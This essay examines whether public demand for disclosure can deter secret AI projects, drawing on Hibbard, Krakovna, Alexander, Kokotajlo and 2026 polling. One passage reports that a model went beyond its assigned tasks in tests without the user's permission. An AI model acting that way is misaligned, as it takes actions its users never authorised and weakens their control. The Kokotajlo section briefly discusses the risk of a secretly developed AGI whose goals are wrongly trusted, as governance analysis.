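# Can public opinion stop secret AI projects? Disclosure of what AI is used for as a governance strategy

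## What counts as a secret AI project, and what disclosure means

A secret AI project is a large effort to build or use advanced artificial intelligence while deliberately hiding its existence, abilities or purpose from the public. A company might run one to stay ahead of competitors, or a government might run one to hide a weapon or surveillance tool. In 2016 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that overwhelming public demand to know what AI is for and how it works would deter such projects or get them found and stopped.

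A few terms help in judging that argument. Exposure is when outsiders learn of a secret project, by whatever means. A sanction is any penalty or restriction that someone imposes afterwards, such as a law, a budget cut, a fine, the departure of customers or staff, or a town's refusal to grant a building permit. Displacement is when a stopped programme continues elsewhere, under another name or in deeper secrecy. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, buy or protest, which can be much less than their poll answers suggest.

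### How a model can exist before the public has it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Such a model consists largely of a huge set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's software adjusts repeatedly during training until the model predicts text well. This takes far too much arithmetic for one machine, so developers spread the work over thousands of specialised chips, called GPUs. The chips must constantly exchange results, so they usually sit close together, in buildings with a great deal of power and cooling. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

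Heavy use of a finished model takes hardware too. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes using an internal model to work on a famous question about the motion of fluids. The group that solved it had about 10,000 AI agents running at once.

Companies train AI models in stages that take months. Meta finished the first stage, pretraining, for a model code-named Avocado at the end of 2025. In January it began post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable one, and aimed to release Avocado in mid-March. But Avocado did worse than rival models on internal tests, and Meta delayed the release until May at the earliest, according to The Indian Express' *Meta delays rollout of new AI model after performance concerns*. So for at least four months, only Meta's staff could try the model.

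Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model inside its own organisation, whether or not the model is ever released. It can begin before outsiders have access to the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the term slightly more narrowly, for systems that only the developer's organisation can access, and distinguishes it from development because the system is already in use for practical work. Staff often use versions without the usual refusals and filters. They may let the model read private code, change experimental code or start training runs on the company's servers, which no customer's chatbot can do.

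In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced AI systems internally first, and to keep a growing number of them internal, possibly permanently. They reasoned that AI researchers are a frontier developer's scarcest and most expensive labour, so a model that does part of their work may be worth more as a private tool than as a product, especially if selling it would show competitors how far ahead the company is.

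### Existence, abilities and use

Kwon and Casper write that regulators cannot reliably find out on their own which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how companies use them. Regulators can learn about a released product from signals such as user reports, press coverage and tests by outside researchers, none of which exist for an internal system. A developer can keep a system's existence, capabilities or use secret while the other two are public.

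The public did not know that Anthropic's "Model 2" existed until the company disclosed it in a risk report in August 2026. By then, Anthropic's staff were already using the model heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work, meaning tasks of many steps that a model carries out largely by itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. Whether Model 2 was a secret AI project is debatable. Anthropic disclosed the model itself, and it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release. Most companies keep quiet about unfinished products, and the definition requires more deliberate concealment than that. But until somebody speaks, outsiders cannot tell ordinary reticence from deliberate concealment.

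An AI system's abilities can stay secret after its existence becomes public. In September 2026, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics, but it did not say which problems or when it would publish the solutions, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. For some weeks, people outside the company knew about the model but could not check what it had done.

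In Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied image-recognition software to drone footage, the secret was how the software was used. The public knew that Google made such software, but did not know until 2018 that Google was supplying it for this purpose. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo names Maven as a recent secret project in the AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Secrets about use may be the hardest to uncover by observation, since a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its chips are computing.

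### What a developer can disclose, and to whom

People who ask for "openness" in AI can mean two different things. Transparency of purpose means telling people what an AI system is used for, who uses it and what it can do. Technical openness means publishing the code, model weights or methods that would let others build or run the system. "Open source" refers to technical openness. For example, Meta's executives debated whether to release Avocado as open source, with parts of its code public for other developers to build on.

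Publishing a model's weights and disclosing what the model is used for are separate choices. A developer could publish the weights and never mention that it also runs the model over its users' private messages. It could also disclose everything it uses its strongest model for while keeping the weights secret. Kokotajlo, who had once thought openness harmful, came to favour roughly this second arrangement, in which the public would know what the latest systems can do and outside scientists could study them, but terrorists could not get the weights. He had earlier pictured a single scale from full secrecy to free weights, which he now calls too simple. The distinction also matters politically, because a company that withholds its weights on security grounds has not yet given a reason for refusing to say what the model is for.

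Disclosure also differs by audience. Anyone can read a public disclosure, while a restricted one goes only to a regulator, an auditor or selected officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a restricted disclosure when he demonstrated Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington before the company had announced it. The demonstration soon became public, and The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* relays an account of it based on three people familiar with the plans. Stix and colleagues want to make such briefings routine. Under what they call targeted transparency, a developer would give cleared staff and government agencies documents on a system's capabilities, test results and safety measures before internal use begins.

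Many arrangements disclose to both audiences. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily, but most customers could not get it. In an April 2026 risk report on the model, Anthropic said it would ask reviewers inside and outside the company whether its redactions were appropriate. The public could read the redacted text but had to rely on the reviewers for the rest.

OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors can see unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to cut confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo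 may explain to readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but considers it much weaker than Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Hibbard's argument depends on who receives the disclosure. Voters cannot object to what a regulator has read in confidence, so restricted disclosure helps public opinion only if an official acts on it, an assessor publishes it or somebody leaks it.

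### The gap between internal and public models

It is hard to say how far the public's knowledge of frontier AI lags behind at any moment. In 2025, Kokotajlo estimated that about three to nine months pass between when a frontier capability first exists and when its developer announces it. He called this a guess and gave no data for it. Nobody seems to have published an estimate in months for 2026.

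The closest evidence is a November 2026 Axios investigation based on conversations with more than two dozen people who knew of internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarizes the findings, saying both companies' unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than their public ones. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* says people at the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. "Far more capable" doesn't measure the gap in time, and the sources are anonymous.

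The companies' own statements also support this. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI officials called the unreleased Astra significantly more capable than the best model the company then offered, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Astra went on sale on 3 September. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that another internal model was "significantly more capable" than Astra. In mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company presented in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, became the strongest OpenAI model available to customers. The internal model from September was still not public on 29 November, when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) appeared.

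Anthropic's gap in the summer was smaller. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, as thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", without a jump like the one between Mythos Preview and its predecessor.

These dates also separate the delay before a company announces a model from the delay before customers can use it. Kokotajlo's guess is about the first. OpenAI began training its September model on 28 August and told the public about it eleven days later, far sooner than the three months in Kokotajlo's guess. It had also published mathematical results from Astra in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, about a month before customers could use the model. But a company chooses which breakthroughs to announce, and a proof of a famous theorem is good publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how long Model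 2 had been running when the company first mentioned it. We can therefore learn little from the quick announcements about capabilities that developers have less reason to advertise, and Kokotajlo's guess could still be right for those.

The wait for access has become longer and less certain. In October 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference, after the model went beyond its assigned tasks in tests without the user's permission. Google presented Gemini 4 Argon in the same period and at first let only selected cybersecurity workers use it. Xataka's *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026) compares the new pattern to the phased trials of a medicine, but notes the drawback that outsiders cannot audit what a company does not open. Google had published Argon's test results, but few outsiders could repeat the tests.

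### The unreleased OpenAI mathematics model

OpenAI's internal model of September 2026 is the clearest case so far of the public seeing a system's output without being able to use the system. The model first became known for its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid equations that carries a million-dollar prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* described the agents that worked on the problem as running on an advanced model unavailable to the public. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that they came from the same model.

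Outsiders learned from this that OpenAI had posed the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, its premium public service. About 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, Infobae reported. A mathematician can run such a check without having access to the model or trusting OpenAI. Other manuscripts needed human readers. OpenAI withdrew three of them after a day because of a sign error and revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

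OpenAI withheld the model's name and the prompts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that the company published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups and gave no date for releasing the model. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wanted OpenAI to also publish the problems the model had failed to solve, which by the company's count ran into the thousands. Without them, outsiders can judge the model's best work but can't tell which kinds of problem it fails to solve. Some mathematicians suspected that the model had generated some of the questions itself, because they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have asked such specialised ones. OpenAI did not reply when Scientific American asked about this.

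So the model's existence was public, and so was a large sample of its abilities in one field chosen by the company. But the proofs don't show whether the model also writes OpenAI's code, searches for security flaws or helps design its successor.

Even this much disclosure did not satisfy all mathematicians. In late September, an independent panel of mathematicians asked AI companies to be more open about the models behind their results, and OpenAI consulted the panel before the October release. But another group, the Association for Human Mathematics, called the mass publication a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

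## The argument that public demand can deter secret projects

Bill Hibbard wrote scientific visualisation software at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He released his program Vis5D as open source in 1989 and was surprised by how helpful its users were. In his 2008 workshop paper *Open Source AI*, he admits that this is only an anecdote but says that it reshaped his political attitudes.

Hibbard's argument in that paper starts with elected officials and company directors, who make decisions for other people and may serve themselves instead, so voters and shareholders need to see what they do. He thought the same applied to AI. Machines much more intelligent than humans would affect everybody, so the people who design them or control the money for them represent everybody, "whether they like it or not". Neither law nor public opinion recognised this in 2008, and he thought a broad public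 movement would have to change both.

Hibbard still sounded conciliatory in October 2015. In *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* (Hibbard, 2015), he blamed competition for the secrecy of AI companies, accepted that Google had valid reasons for keeping secrets, and asked for a balance between its interests and the public's.

Five months later, Hibbard started a petition with Nick Baladis, a student at MIT, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher in Hong Kong. iCog Labs, a technology firm in Addis Ababa, put it online. *Transparent AI* invited people to sign if they agreed that open development was the best option for humanity. In the accompanying article, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues called for transparency about both what AI is used for and how it works. They expected computer scientists to find and fix flaws in published systems.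 They also expected people who knew about military AI to press for treaties like the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and people who knew that a chatbot was steering their votes or purchases to resist it.

A few days later, when critics complained that open-source AI would help dangerous people, Hibbard (2016) turned to secret projects in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He said his goal was a world where public opinion was overwhelmingly for transparency and against secret, large-scale AI projects. Governments would respond by finding and stopping such projects, using AI to help them search, and the best developers would not want to work on them. His model was the outrage of Volkswagen owners when they learned that the company had lied about its emissions software.

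In 2017, Hibbard refused to sign the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines for AI that came out of a conference in California. Two of the principles asked for transparency, but only about why an AI system had caused harm and how it had reached a judicial decision. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) argued that developers should tell everyone the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems.

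Hibbard (2023), in *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent*, proposed that a country should deny internet access to any AI system that communicates with the public unless the system is totally transparent. Its owner would have to publish the system's source code, design documents, training procedures, and the goals and instructions given to it. He pointed out that China already blocks online services whose content it dislikes, so democracies could block opaque AI too. However, the proposal has a large gap, because it would not cover a model that only the developer's own staff use.

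### Five premises

Hibbard never set the argument out step by step, but it depends on five premises:

1. Early human-level AI will need resources that few institutions hold.
2. Projects of that size are hard to hide.
3. AI will improve slowly enough for politics to respond.
4. Governments will act on overwhelming public opinion.
5. Good developers will refuse to work in secret.

If the first four hold, a government can find a secret project and stop it. The fifth could work even if nobody finds the project, by depriving it of talented staff.

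Hibbard was right that few institutions would hold the resources. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But he was wrong about which institutions they would be. In 2008 he wrote that democratic governments controlled far greater technological resources than anyone else and would therefore win a race to build superhuman AI. According to Epoch AI, the private sector's share of AI computing capacity grew from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. So a government that wants to stop a large secret project will often face a company that has more AI hardware than the government does.

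The concentration also matters less once a model's weights are public. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, by Epoch AI's measure of overall capability. Watching a handful of companies might reveal who first reaches a given level of ability, but within months many others can have a system about as capable.

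The evidence is mixed on whether secret projects are hard to hide. Hibbard expected their use of processors, network bandwidth and electricity to reveal them, and large AI sites are conspicuous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. But Epoch AI noted in 2026 that most AI computing probably takes place outside the leading AI companies, so a building full of chips could be doing many things besides training a frontier model.

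He also expected that a secret system would be discovered because it would need to interact with the world to learn. This prediction has proved less accurate. The public did not know about Anthropic's Model 2 until the company mentioned it, even though staff were already using it heavily. Kokotajlo thinks a company could keep even human-level AI secret, unless training it required, for example, continuous learning from millions of customers.

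Hibbard expected slow progress for several reasons. He thought the winner of the race to human-level AI would already be using its computers fairly efficiently, which would leave little room for a sudden jump. He also argued that a system needs time to acquire knowledge because it must interact with the world to get it. Finally, he noted that a signal takes about the same number of steps to cross the brain in mammals whose brain volumes differ by a factor of ten thousand, because each neuron in a larger brain has more connections. If AI works similarly, the number of connections must grow faster than the number of neurons, which makes explosive growth difficult.

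People did get to know weaker AI first, as Hibbard predicted in 2008 when he wrote that talking computers would start the political debate. But he also predicted that years or even decades might pass between human-level AI and an explosive increase in intelligence, and his reasons look less convincing now. Private AI computing capacity has been growing 2.7-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, which multiplies it almost twentyfold in three years. Hibbard himself described a loop in which intelligence earns money and money buys more intelligence, which is a reason to expect resources to grow quickly. OpenAI published hundreds of results from its unreleased mathematics model less than six weeks after it began training the model. Few legislatures could respond to a particular model in that time, though this speed doesn't prove that AI will suddenly become superhuman.

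Hibbard offered the least support for his claim that governments obey overwhelming public opinion. He recognised one threat to it, regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to oversee it. His remedy was an informed public. People would not need disclosure in order to demand it, because they can oppose secret AI projects in general without knowing of any particular one, just as they can oppose bribery. But it is difficult to get a large majority to care about such an abstract rule, and Hibbard had trouble even reaching an audience. His online list of writings, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, includes a series of letters and articles on AI that the *New York Times* did not print, among them a 2019 piece called "We Need AI Transparency".

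As for developers, in 2016 Hibbard could point to Google DeepMind, which was making some of its work open source. By October 2024, frontier companies rarely published their most advanced research, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). OpenAI's founders had planned for this. In an early email quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, wrote that as AI gets closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Hibbard was right that openness attracted talented people, but he seems to have been wrong that they would leave when it ended, or at least too few left to stop the work.

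A developer can withhold its methods and still say what its models are for, so less publishing doesn't necessarily mean more secret projects in Hibbard's sense. His list also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly for AI transparency in June 2025.

### Krakovna's objection: disclose the purpose, withhold the code

In *Getting the word out about the petition*, Hibbard (2016) asked members of an online discussion group on 15 March to publicise the petition. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce risks from AI, replied that evening that it was very important for people to know what AI is used for and how it works. But she thought it was a mistake for the petition to combine this with open-sourcing advanced AI, because laypeople could do harm with buggy code and bad actors could misuse it. She added that OpenAI, despite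 its name, did not feel obliged to share everything either.

Hibbard replied the next day, defending the petition. He accepted that open source might help malicious or careless developers but thought governments could detect and stop their systems. He wanted the code because outsiders have to take a company's word if it only has to describe the purpose of its AI. Trade secrecy had let Volkswagen lie to the public about what its software did.

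That August, Krakovna (2016) developed a compromise in *Clopen AI*. She distinguished technical information, such as code and data, from strategic information, such as a developer's goals and forecasts. She cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that openness about strategy is probably beneficial, but divided technical information further. Research papers seemed safer to her than code, since outsiders often struggle to reproduce a system from a paper alone. A developer could also publish the code that defines the AI's goal while withholding the code that makes it good at achieving that goal. The public could then check the goal without being able to build the system.

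This would have answered Hibbard's Volkswagen example quite well if AI systems still had a separate, readable goal. But most of a language model's behaviour comes from training and is stored in its weights. If the training examples led a model to favour its owner's products, for example, reading the code would not show it. Companies do publish documents about how they want their models to behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's model spec, but outsiders need tests to find out whether the models follow them.

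Hibbard's 2023 list partly reflects this change, since it includes training procedures and owners' instructions. But he still wanted everything public, and he rejected confidential audits because he did not trust any small group with so much power. Krakovna thought it would be difficult to check how much technical information a company was sharing, and so difficult to enforce either complete openness or complete secrecy. She suggested that the leading companies agree on guidelines. Hibbard wanted a law instead, but it would face the same difficulty.

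Krakovna's position is stronger when it comes to deterring secret projects. People can object to an AI system that secretly manipulates voters if they know that it exists and what it does, even if they can't run a copy. Hibbard is right that somebody has to check the developer's account, but outside testers with access to the model could do much of that without the developer publishing its weights.

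### Alexander's objection: openness helps the careless

The critics Hibbard was answering had relied heavily on *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2015). It responded to the founding of OpenAI, whose leaders then promised to make everything they developed available to everyone. Alexander compared them to an imaginary group in the 1920s that fears one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. The group discovers a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but that destroys half the world if the builder makes a mistake. To prevent a monopoly, the group sends instructions to every household.

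Alexander then imagines two AI developers. "Dr. Good" spends years testing a system before running it at full power, while "Dr. Amoral" wants only to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can use them immediately and skip the tests, so the most careless developer in the world sets the pace for everyone.

The danger is greatest in what Alexander calls a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or months. He thought evolution offered a precedent, since it took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons. If AI developed like this, there would be no time to correct a badly designed system and no benefit in everyone having one. He agreed that openness would make more sense if progress were slow and AI easy to control.

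He also considered that a corporation might secretly build an AI more powerful than the US government. He found this "sort of scary" but hard to worry much about, because being ruled by Google co-founder Larry Page would still be much better than extinction. If a company gained power more slowly, he expected the government to notice and break it up or regulate it.

Hibbard disagreed with nearly all of this. He expected a slow takeoff, for the reasons above, but he did not share Alexander's view that it would lead to many roughly equal AIs, because he thought early leaders would use their profits to extend their lead. The public would then live with a few very powerful systems, and somebody would have to make sure their owners behaved. "But how do we know 'Dr. Good' really is good?" he asked. He also thought AI's complexity would make it easy for companies to capture their regulators. In 2008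 he had already rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, writing that a ruling group that uses them destroys wealth and loses legitimacy, while one that uses AI selfishly becomes more powerful.

Goertzel (2016), in *Transparent AGI*, replied that secrecy makes sense only if advanced AI depends on one simple trick and we trust whoever knows it. If building it takes years of work on many components, he argued, employees will change jobs and take the secrets with them. He also argued that a large and varied community would build a better system than a company with narrow commercial goals. He denied that Alexander's side had a decisive argument for secrecy, though he did not claim to have one for openness.

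So far AI has looked more like Goertzel's description. Training GPT-6 Astra took a whole site full of chips, so a careless amateur could not repeat it at home after reading a paper. But anyone with published weights can skip the training, so Alexander's objection still applies to technical openness. It has much less force against transparency of purpose. If OpenAI announced that an unreleased model was designing its successor, Dr. Amoral would learn about the project but would not get the model's weights.

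### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI before he founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In an April 2025 essay for the group, he reaches a conclusion close to Hibbard's. Hibbard feared most that AI would manipulate the public in conversation, while Kokotajlo fears an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that the public never interacts with. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

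He expects a company that builds AGI to hide it for months and use it to automate its own research, quickly producing something stronger. The company's leaders would worry about public backlash and competitors racing to catch up, and might privately worry about being shut down. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly for fear of losing their funding.

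Kokotajlo predicts that the company would nevertheless tell the White House. If the president first heard about the project from a whistleblower, he might shut it down. If he already knew about it and had agreed to protect it from China, he would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. Hibbard's argument depends on governments to stop secret projects. Kokotajlo's scenario is a serious problem for that argument because the part of the government best able to stop the project is helping to hide it.

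A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and officials would make the major decisions about it. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely believe, wrongly, that a superhuman system shared their goals. If it did share their goals, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

He had once opposed openness for much the same reason as Alexander. He thought that openness would intensify the race, that somebody careless or power-hungry would then win, and that the best protection was for good people to develop the technology first. He gives two main reasons for changing his mind. First, companies now seem to be racing about as hard as they can anyway, and he expects the Chinese government to learn what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does. Second, he came to believe that even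 well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

He and the policy analyst Dean Ball had already proposed four measures in 2024. Under the Foundation for American Innovation proposal, a developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, without having to explain how it achieved the capability. A government institute could make the announcement and keep the company anonymous. Developers would also publish the goals they train their models to follow and their safety cases, which are their arguments that a system won't cause a catastrophe. The law would protect employees who report violations or extreme risks.

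In 2025 he went further, proposing that chief executives say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. Once a company's AI reached a certain score on agreed tests, the company would have to keep a public record of what its best internal systems could do. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He estimates that these measures would apply ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to the safety arguments.

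None of this requires a company to publish its weights. Outside researchers would send questions to a model on the company's servers, so they could study its behaviour without being able to copy it. This is close to what Krakovna asked for in 2016, but it specifies in much more detail who would get access. Kokotajlo says he is less confident in the particular measures than in his diagnosis.

Readers raised several objections under an online forum's copy of the AI Futures Project essay. One thought the disclosures would show competitors which research directions worked and help them attract investment. Another replied that people in the industry mostly know already, and that it is outsiders who struggle to separate real progress from hype. The same critic saw a 2 to 20 per cent chance that public pressure would reduce spending on safety, but expected transparency to increase it overall. A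 third reader doubted that informing the public would spread power, because no existing political process can turn the wishes of a whole population into instructions for an AI.

Kokotajlo doesn't rely on disclosure alone, and has long said that a serious slowdown would need international agreement. In 2026 his group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which, according to Semafor, calls on the United States and China to work together to temporarily pause frontier research.

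### When does secrecy stop paying?

The company Kokotajlo describes hides its AGI partly because it fears the public. Hibbard expected public opinion to discourage secrecy, but in this case it encourages secrecy. A simple calculation shows when each effect is stronger. Neither Hibbard nor Kokotajlo made this calculation, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a developer has decided to build an AI system and is choosing whether to do so openly or in secret. Four quantities matter:

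- G is what it gains from secrecy, such as a longer lead over its competitors.
- P is the penalty it would suffer for an open project, because people dislike AI. This might include protests, refused building permits or restrictive laws.
- d is the chance that outsiders discover a secret project in time to act.
- L is the extra penalty it can expect, if they do discover it, for having hidden it.

An open developer gets nothing from secrecy and pays P, so its result is −P. A secret developer gains G, and has a chance d of paying both penalties, so its result is on average G − d(P + L). Openness is the better choice if

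−P > G − d(P + L),

which means that

L > (G + (1 − d)P) / d.

The term (1 − d)P appears because hiding gives the developer a chance to avoid the ordinary penalty. The extra penalty has to offset that advantage as well as G. It also has to be larger when exposure is unlikely, because the developer will probably never incur it.

If G is 5, L must exceed these amounts:

| Chance of exposure in time | Public hostile to AI itself (P = 10) | Public not hostile to AI itself (P = 0) |
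|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.75 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 65 | 25 |

If each unit were a billion dollars, a developer with a one-in-five chance of exposure would choose openness only if it expected an extra penalty of more than $65 billion. Without the hostility to AI, $25 billion would be enough. Hostility to AI itself therefore raises the reward for hiding, whereas hostility to secrecy lowers it by increasing L.

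The difference matters most when exposure is unlikely. Each additional unit of P raises the necessary L by one unit if the chance of exposure is 50%, and by four units if the chance is 20%.

L is also an average over what might happen after exposure. If the developer thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that anybody will punish it for hiding, the punishment must be twice as large, or more than 130 in the hardest case in the table. A company's losses are limited, however. If L could never exceed 30, a developer facing P = 10 would choose openness only if the chance of exposure were above 37.5 per cent. With P = 0, about 17 per cent would be enough.

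The calculation assumes that the developer keeps G even after exposure. If exposure eliminated that gain, the conclusion would be the same, but the thresholds for P = 10 would fall from 20 to 15 at even odds and from 65 to 60 at one in five.

It also assumes that the developer will build the system either openly or secretly, whereas many people who are hostile to AI don't want it built at all. Suppose the project is worth 8 to the developer, apart from any gain from secrecy, and L is 20. An open project would then lose 2, so public hostility would deter it. But with a one-in-five chance of exposure, a secret project would still be worth 7, so the developer could go ahead in secret. If the chance of exposure were one in two, the secret project would also lose 2, and the developer would do better to abandon it.

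Kokotajlo's proposals can be read as attempts to raise d and L. A chief executive who has publicly promised not to train AGI in secret has more to lose if the company does it anyway, and employees who can speak freely make exposure more likely. A president who takes part in the secrecy lowers both, because he can help silence whistleblowers and has little reason to punish the company.

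## What the public wants, and whether governments follow

The risk a developer faces from exposure depends on whether the public would punish it for hiding an AI system or only for building one. Pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about AI in 2026, but very few asked about secrecy.

### What pollsters have asked

Labels on AI-made content are among the most popular AI policies. In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters from 28 February to 2 March 2026, 89 per cent thought people should be clearly told when online images, videos or text come from AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults on 19–23 March and found that 45 per cent wanted the federal government to require disclosure of AI-generated images or audio in political advertisements, while another 38 per cent wanted to ban them. These answers are weak evidence for Hibbard's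 argument, because people who object to being fooled by a fake video may not care what a company runs on its own servers.

Most Americans also want more regulation in general. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 74 per cent of respondents said the government was not "doing enough to regulate the use of AI", including 59 per cent of Republicans and 88 per cent of Democrats. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults a similar question on 9–13 October, and two-thirds said the government was doing too little, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

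A question that mentions a drawback is a better test of public support. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in late September that 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 per cent opposed it. But a company could show an independent assessor in confidence that it meets the standards, without telling the public anything new.

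Majorities also want AI to slow down, though their size varies considerably between polls. In an AP-NORC poll before the November midterm elections, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow, AP reported. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults over the four days to 20 September, 55 per cent said slowing AI down would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad, while the rest were unsure or did not answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A few days later, a Quinnipiac University poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do. In that poll, 47 per cent chose slowing down and 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, a total of 77 per cent.

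In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, very few wanted to stop AI completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict Quinnipiac's 30 per cent, since a pause until somebody has checked the systems is much easier to accept than a permanent stop.

All these answers measure discontent with AI or with how fast it is developing. As the deterrence calculation showed, such hostility can encourage a developer to hide its work. But people can want oversight without being hostile to AI. Navigator Research found that a majority wanted more regulation even among people with a favourable view of AI.

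### Disclosure of what companies build

The March survey by Quinnipiac University Poll came closer to Hibbard's subject. When asked whether businesses were doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI, 76 per cent of respondents said no and 12 per cent said yes. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say no, but 67 per cent still did. These answers show a very broad demand for transparency of purpose. "Businesses" includes insurers that sort claims with AI and shops that answer customers with chatbots, and respondents probably thought of companies like these before they thought of a frontier developer's research.

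In a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults on 18–19 June, 89 per cent supported requiring AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent reviews before deployment (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, Verasight, 2026). If a publication requirement covered systems that only staff use, the public would at least learn that those systems exist. But the question about test results did not mention internal systems, and many respondents may have pictured a chatbot about to go on sale.

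Verasight's other questions give reason to doubt that 89 per cent of Americans have a considered view on this. The four answers to the question about test results, from strong support to strong opposition, add up to 100 per cent, which leaves nobody undecided. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety. That question let them answer that they were not familiar enough with the situation, and 56 per cent did. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 46 per cent said they didn't know enough to say whether the people leading AI development represented their interests.

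There is also some support for protecting employees who might expose a secret project. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 10–11 June. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it reports that 70 per cent of Republicans and 68 per cent of Democrats supported whistleblower protections for employees of AI companies.

Few pollsters, if any, seem to have asked whether a company should have to tell the public about a model that only its own staff use, or what should happen to a company that hid one. So the overwhelming public opposition to secret projects that Hibbard hoped for may already exist, but the polls do not establish it.

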